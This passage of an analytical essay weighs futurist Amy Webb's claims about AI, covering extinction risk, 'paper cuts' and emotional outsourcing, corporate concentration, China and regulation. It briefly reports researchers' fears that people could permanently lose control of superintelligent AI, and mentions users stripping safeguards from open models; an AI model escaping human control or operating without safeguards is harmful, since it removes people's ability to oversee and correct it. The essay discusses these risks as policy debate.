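Webb also called apocalyptic stories a "diversion from doing the hard work of leadership" and said people were burning their mental energy on dystopian science fiction. She would rather they discussed biology. Researchers in Japan are working on ways to turn skin cells into embryos, which could help people with fertility problems. She expects this to cause a far greater uproar than the cloning of Dolly the sheep did in the 1990s.

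This is good advice for most of the people who hire her, since the head of a supermarket chain can do a lot about a failing AI pilot but very little about superintelligence. But Webb says she also works with most of the technology companies, and the advice doesn't suit the head of an AI laboratory, whose hard work includes deciding whether the next system is safe to build.

Fear of extinction also shows little sign of displacing other worries. Axios reports that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream concern. Ibrahim, who signed the 2023 statement, told Royle that reducing the risks and making the most of the opportunities "go hand in hand", and that it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk.

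### What the worried researchers reply

People who take extinction seriously have an argument independent of viral posts: AI is starting to speed up AI research, and if that continues, it could produce systems more capable than people before anyone can understand them. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems do what people want. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on this problem, expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence unless the methods improve, and says most people could then die. OpenAI appointed him to its board and its safety committee in September 2026, according to Axios.

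Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further that week. He put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people read his post as marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, but telling investors that the product may kill them is an odd way to attract them. Webb complained in March about prominent AI people who hint that they are building something dark and can't discuss it, whereas Hubinger said plainly what he feared.

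Politicians have begun to respond. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators on AI's dangers.

Webb could have drawn stronger support from Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticise the estimates of extinction risk rather than the motives behind them. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they point out that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes. There is no such record for human extinction, and no tested theory for calculating the odds. A forecaster's success with elections or wars is weak evidence of their skill at predicting an event that has never happened. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates.

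That is a serious objection to Hubinger's 10 per cent, and to the 10 to 20 per cent that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has given for the next three decades. It doesn't show that the risk is negligible, because an unreliable estimate can also be too low. Ibrahim told Royle that the odds are "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Axios compares the situation to an airliner whose maker gives its next model a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and passengers would refuse to board even if that figure were rough.

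Webb does not appear to have publicly given any odds of human extinction. The 80 per cent chances she gave to bad outcomes in 2022 and 2023 were for scenarios about matters such as data scraping and surveillance. She also seems not to have commented on the March 2023 open letter in which technologists and researchers called for a six-month halt to developing more powerful AI (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Her earlier writing suggests some sympathy for such a halt. AI and Faith quotes her as arguing in *The Big Nine* that developers should keep AI "boxed in" until they know that the benefits outweigh the possible harm.

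### Paper cuts

Webb is more afraid of a life in which AI makes so many small decisions that people stop noticing them. She told SXSW Sydney in October 2023 that it would feel like thousands of paper cuts. The image comes from *The Big Nine*, where the chapter on the pragmatic scenario is called "Learning to Live with Millions of Paper Cuts". By 2023 she was using it for her catastrophic scenario, which had changed from genocide to bland recommendations. She gave an early example in 2019, in WPR's *Futurist Says ‘Our Best Futures Never Come Fully Formed, Or Automatically’*, when she described an Amazon-connected refrigerator that stays shut because its owner has eaten enough calories that day.

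In Sydney, Webb used the example of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. She tried its ChatGPT-powered recipe tool, which filled her basket with ingredients that were all from the same brand. Hickman (2023), in *Those of you who work in CPG or retail*, reports that she told people in consumer goods that this "completely destroys your business", because shoppers may ask for whatever is cheapest.

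A shopping tool that fills the basket with one brand without telling the shopper takes a choice away from them. If a shopper tells the tool to buy the cheapest pasta, the shopper has made the choice, and the company that spent money on advertising loses out. Webb's audience had good reason to fear both, but only the first reduces human agency. Her evidence for it was a single trial, which can't show whether the tool favoured one brand in general.

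The larger worry deserves more than one example about shopping, and some researchers consider it an existential risk in its own right. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces both, people could permanently lose their influence even if no machine rebels. Webb contrasts the small harms she calls paper cuts with killer robots, but on this view enough of those harms could add up to an existential catastrophe.

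#### Emotional outsourcing

In 2026 Webb extended the idea from shopping to feelings. Her firm uses the term "emotional outsourcing" for people turning to AI for the reassurance and companionship they used to get from one another. She told Masters of Scale that some friction is good for people. Asking a friend whether a new boyfriend is really interested takes effort, and the friend may disagree. A chatbot is free and answers at any hour, so people don't bother with a second opinion. She blames poor planning more than malice, but expects others to look for ways to exploit what people confide, for profit or to oppress them.

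Webb claims that 30 to 50 per cent of Americans have used ChatGPT for mental health. The upper figure is almost certainly too high. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT for any purpose. Use has grown since then, but half the country would still be a surprisingly large share for mental health alone.

The figure may come from a survey by Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues, *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources* (2025), which found that nearly 49 per cent of respondents had used LLMs for psychological support. All respondents already used LLMs and reported a mental health condition. This striking result about a vulnerable group would have supported Webb's argument well enough without her applying it to the whole population.

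#### Learned helplessness

At a Fortune conference in October 2026, Webb applied a similar worry to companies. She described getting into New York taxis whose drivers hand her a phone and ask her to type in the address. She said they rely so heavily on navigation apps that there is "a certain amount of learned helplessness". Lichtenberg reports that Webb saw the same thing in some business leaders.

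Psychologists use the term for something more specific. In experiments in the 1960s, dogs that had received shocks they could not stop learned that nothing they did made a difference, and later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. A taxi driver who uses a navigation app has let a skill fade but can still get to the airport. The term better fits another of Webb's examples, executives who pay outside firms to build technology central to their business and then get stuck.

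Michelle Kwon, the chief operating officer of the AI video company Runway, described the opposite experience at the same event. Runway's employees, including teams outside engineering, had built about 215 apps for one another since earlier in the year. A company that makes AI tools presumably attracts people who enjoy them, so an insurer might not do as well. But the example suggests that employers partly determine whether AI makes workers more dependent or more capable.

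## What does she say about concentrated power and regulation?

Webb has argued since 2019 that a handful of companies control AI and that the pressures on them make it hard to prioritize safety. Her explanation of how power concentrates has held up better than her list of the companies that hold it. She is vaguer about remedies. In 2026 she dismissed regulation as "a look back", although some recent laws impose duties before anything goes wrong.

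### The nine companies

In *The Big Nine*, Webb argues that six American and three Chinese companies are shaping AI. *Amy Webb on the Future of AI* (Lew, 2019) lists them as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple in the United States, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in China.

The six American companies answer to the market. In PBS's *Author Amy Webb on Her New Book* (2019), she said their shareholders had "less and less patience", so the companies lacked the time to assess risks or test systems properly. She pointed to Google, whose investors had just been alarmed by the size of its research budget.

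In her view, the three Chinese companies answer to the government. When PBS asked whether they were part of a larger geopolitical strategy, she conceded that nothing on paper would confirm it, but said it looked that way to her. Better evidence came in November 2020, when Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, from listing its shares two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised regulators in public. The episode shows that Beijing can overrule these companies, but it also suggests that they don't always share its aims.

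OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field in 2026, and neither was on Webb's list. Anthropic was founded in 2021, but OpenAI was more than three years old when the book came out. The list also leaves out Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and the Chinese companies Huawei and DeepSeek. Of the companies on the list, IBM no longer competes to build the most capable models, and Apple agreed in January 2026 to use Google's Gemini for Siri.

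Webb could fairly answer that the newcomers rent their computers from companies she did list. The group is still very small, though the names have changed since 2019. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic relies on Amazon and Google, which have both invested in it. The cloud companies have also come to depend on these customers. In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of the commercial business it had under contract but had yet to deliver.

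Webb told SXSW in 2023 that cloud infrastructure had become so complicated and expensive that only a few providers could house the new AI systems, according to AI Business. ChatGPT's training had taken 10,000 Nvidia processors, more than would fit in most offices. She also expected prices to fall, which is compatible with so few companies being able to provide the infrastructure. Answering a question gets cheaper as chips and software improve, but developers of leading models spend the savings on bigger ones, so a newcomer who wants to build a rival still has to pay for the data centre.

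### Greed and debt

Webb has changed her explanation of why technology companies think short-term. In 2019 she said that investors punished companies for spending on research. In a March 2026 interview with Info-Tech Research Group, she blamed greed, saying that companies had taken too much of investors' money to think far ahead. She considered whether policy and regulation were to blame and decided they were not.

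Both explanations could be right for their time, but a theory that predicts short-sightedness whether investors are stingy or generous is hard to test. It also doesn't fit well with the spending, since data centres take years to pay off. In her later interview with Masters of Scale, Webb answered that big technology companies spend heavily on improving what they already have and show "zero appetite for experimentation". She offered to debate anyone who disagreed and said she had "receipts", but didn't produce them.

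She sees the same short-sightedness in other industries. In her March interview with Masters of Scale, she said smart leaders were making "really stupid decisions" to reach a profit margin that was "a made-up number". She wouldn't give the numbers, because listeners would recognise the companies. She also blames boards for increasingly promoting finance chiefs to run companies because they seem safe.

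Webb carelessly described the capital OpenAI has raised since 2023 as debt, but most of it came from investors buying a stake, and a company doesn't have to repay them. Some of the heaviest borrowing is by companies that build data centres for OpenAI, such as Oracle. An opinion article in UnHerd argues more carefully that AI companies and their partners may have to repay loans before their investments start to pay off.

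She also said that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were each spending more than $200 billion on data centres in 2026. In February, Amazon had forecast total capital spending of about $200 billion, and Google's parent company had forecast no more than $185 billion. She was still right about the scale of the spending. Fortune (2025) reported that the three companies and Meta had together pledged $320 billion for 2025, a record at the time.

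#### Is it the dotcom bubble again?

The headline of Lichtenberg's August 2026 interview with Webb describes the AI economy as "playing out like the dotcom bubble, except worse". Webb told him it was "not a normal dotcom bubble", and she was thinking less about share prices than about the companies that buy AI. She said AI makes production cheap but "everything else in companies much more expensive". For example, teams often run pilots without involving the legal and IT departments, so they have to start from zero each time. She expects a reckoning as early as 2027.

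The AI companies have plenty of revenue, whereas many dotcom companies had hardly any. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had almost tripled in a year. It also reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in. The journalist Thompson has lost confidence in the bubble story because historic spending has coincided with a similar surge in revenue. That surge may be slowing, at least at OpenAI. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months.

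Strong revenue doesn't rule out Webb's worry, because it includes money from customers whose pilots are failing. In the Bain survey that Lichtenberg cites, 90 per cent of companies were increasing their AI budgets, even though many had saved less than they had hoped. If Webb is right, they will eventually cut those budgets and the AI companies' revenue will fall. Her phrase "as early as 2027" sets no deadline, so another year of growth wouldn't prove her wrong.

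### The corporate panopticon

Webb's other concern about corporate power is surveillance. She told Masters of Scale in March that China had built its system from the top down, while Western companies had put together a "corporate panopticon" of private sensors without anyone planning it. She acknowledged benefits such as loyalty points and spam filters, but it bothers her that people give up their data for convenience and then "don't know how or why decisions are being made".

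Webb objects mainly to the secrecy of corporate surveillance. She says most people have no idea that companies are watching them, and people who don't know that can't change their behaviour. An insurer could raise someone's premium because of data from their car, and the driver might never learn why. In a panopticon, by contrast, prisoners know that a guard in a central tower can see every cell. They can't tell when he is looking, so they behave as if he always is. Webb placed the panopticon's invention in 17th-century France, but the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed it in the late 18th century.

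It is also an odd example of concentrated power, because Webb says "millions of different entities" do the watching. She came closer to explaining the connection in an earlier interview, Masters of Scale's *Prepare for a ‘technology supercycle’*, where she said, without giving figures, that device makers and technology companies hold most of the sensor data. As sensors spread, those companies could learn far more about people than any shop or bank knows.

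In 2019 she was more worried that China's version would spread. Lew quotes her warning that without social credit scores, Americans "could get locked out from the global economy" within a decade. With three years to go, there is little sign of this. China has never given all its citizens a single score. Its system is mostly official records and blacklists, such as lists of people who ignore court orders. Webb still referred to a "social credit score system" in 2026.

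### An American free-for-all and a Chinese plan

Webb calls the American approach to AI "totally laissez-faire". As she describes it, companies try everything, capital follows, a few people end up with the power, and lawsuits come afterwards. She says China is letting the United States pay for the research while preparing its own population to use the results. "10 years from now, China's going to leapfrog us," she told Masters of Scale in March.

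She also said that the United States had no plan under the present administration or the two before it. That is wrong as stated, because the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 measures in July 2025. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper by American Global Strategies, a consultancy that supports the plan, says the plan addresses infrastructure, regulation, talent and innovation. Webb complained in particular about places where people can't get online, but Congress had set aside $42 billion for broadband in 2021. She made a similar complaint to PBS in March 2019, less than a month after President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI.

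Her case is stronger if a plan has to outlast a president. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, and Webb told Info-Tech Research Group that policy "whiplash" had made it hard to do business. The American and Chinese plans also have different aims. The American one is mostly about staying ahead in building AI, while China's government announced in August 2025 that it wanted AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

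Webb has also long worried about government staffing. In a 2019 Wired article, quoted in NYU Stern's *Professor Amy Webb's forthcoming book* (2019), she warned that Washington couldn't lure AI experts away from well-paid jobs, whatever orders a president signed. Seven years later, she said the country was giving people "zero reason" to go into government.

The leapfrog forecast is hard to test because Webb didn't say what China would lead in. She talks most about getting everyone online, and China is still behind the US in that. About 80 per cent of its people use the internet, compared with more than 90 per cent of Americans. It is much further behind in computing. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus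 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

That figure compares two sites, not two countries, and a country can use AI well without owning the biggest data centre. Still, serving 1.4 billion people takes a lot of chips. Webb's forecast runs to 2036, which gives Huawei time to make them. She seems wrong that China is putting innovation aside in the meantime, since DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories release models that compete with American ones. UnHerd considers it a risk for Wall Street that China's open-source software could overtake the leading American companies.

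### What she would do about it

Webb's earliest proposals relied heavily on the companies. Lew reports that Webb wanted their funders to give developers "more breathing room" and to let them spend part of the research budget on assessing risks. She also suggested making the nine companies' systems work together. She writes in NYU Stern's *In an excerpt from her new book* (2019) that the public must "empower and embolden" the nine to change course. HuffPost objected that this would give still more power to companies that many people already feared. The objection has some force, particularly as most of the technology companies are now her clients.

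Webb proposed a Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation, an international body to set best practices for AI. NYU Stern's *In an op-ed, Professor Amy Webb underscores the importance of collaboration* (2019) quotes her argument that rules have to be specific to work, but that AI was moving so fast that any written in 2019 "would be outdated by the time they went into effect". The alliance would include China and bring together researchers, economists, game theorists, futurists and others. *Why AI is a threat to democracy*, Hao's interview with Webb for MIT Technology Review, describes its purpose as creating global norms so that AI reflects more than American and Chinese ideals.

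The United Nations now has something similar. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported in July that governments, scientists and civil society groups were gathering in Geneva for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and that the UN's Scientific Panel on AI had just released a preliminary report. Neither body can compel a company to do anything. Webb doesn't say in her published summaries whether her alliance could, or why a company under pressure from Wall Street or Beijing would follow its advice.

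#### A chain of accountability

In her 2024 talk, Webb called for an "accountability chain" in AI development and said the need was becoming urgent as AGI approached, according to Silicon Hills News. She also wanted an overhaul of the industry's incentives and government help in managing the transition. Silicon Hills News and HackerNoon both mention her concern about open models, which anyone can download. Developers can't withdraw these models after release, and users can remove the safeguards.

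A chain of accountability is hardest to design for open models. Suppose one company releases a model, a stranger removes its safeguards, a second company builds it into a product, and a customer uses that product to commit fraud. Holding the first company responsible would discourage it from releasing open models. Blaming only the fraudster would give everyone else little reason to be careful. The summaries of Webb's talk don't cover how she would divide the responsibility.

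#### Regulation as "a look back"

By 2026 Webb wanted governments to rethink what regulation is. "It's not a plan for the future," she told Info-Tech Research Group, adding that she saw nobody truly innovating in it. In 2019 she had wanted the alliance to provide "some kind of guardrails", but when el Kaliouby suggested that word in 2026, Webb replied that it "evokes a sense of regulation". She meant that companies should think through the consequences before they release something.

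Her model for doing better is a meeting of geneticists at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. She brought it up when Nielson wondered whether the public should be kept distracted while experts got on with the work, and she fetched an old copy of Rolling Stone that had an article about the meeting. The scientists had invited journalists to watch them discuss the dangers of their own research, and she believes this gave the public better information and set genetic engineering "on a good course".

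Asilomar produced safety rules as well as good publicity. In 1974 leading biologists had called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the meeting, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under the new rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them, and the scientists ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded.

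In Webb's favourite example, therefore, people wrote rules before any disaster had happened, which she says regulation can't do. The example doesn't fully support her faith in openness either. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by plans for a new laboratory at Harvard, imposed its own temporary halt on some of the research. AI would also be harder to govern this way, because the geneticists depended largely on public grants, which the government could withhold, while private investors fund the leading AI companies. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, but nobody had the power to enforce them.

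Some AI laws already address risks in advance. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses, including some kinds of social scoring, and divides duties among those who develop, import, sell and use AI systems, much like the chain of accountability Webb asked for. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state.

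The history of the European law partly supports Webb. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. But rules don't have to be as rigid as Webb assumed in 2019. Legislators did update the law, and they let the Commission adjust the computing threshold that triggers the strictest duties.

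Politics may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Democracy Now! describes an executive order that Trump signed in December 2025 to bar states from regulating AI. An order can't repeal a state law, so Trump used this one to direct the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. SB 53 also carries a maximum fine of only $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Webb blames greed for the industry's short-term thinking, but she hasn't said how large a penalty would need to be to change it.
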